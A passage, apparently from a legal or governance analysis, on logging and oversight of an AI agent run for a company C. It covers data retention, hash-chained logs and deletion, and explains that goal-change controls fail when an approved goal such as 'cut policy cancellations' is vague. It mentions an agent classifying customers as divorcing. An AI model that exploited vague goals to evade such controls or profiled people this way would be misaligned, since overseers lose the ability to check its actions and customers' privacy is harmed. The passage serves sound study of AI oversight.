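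Detailed logs create a further risk for the customers. A full record of C's run includes the contact histories and a list of people the agent classified as divorcing, so C has to secure it, limit access to it and delete it on time. The AEPD recommends traceability but also strict retention periods. A hash chain complicates deletion, because removing an entry breaks the chain. C could keep only the hashes in the chain and store the personal data separately, so that it could delete the data without breaking the chain. After deletion, C could still prove that an entry had existed, but not what it contained.

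All of these methods compare what the agent did with what C approved, and a goal as vague as "cut policy cancellations" gives them little to compare against. A goal-change control might classify every step as part of the approved goal, and even a perfect log of the run would not show whether C had meant to approve those steps.
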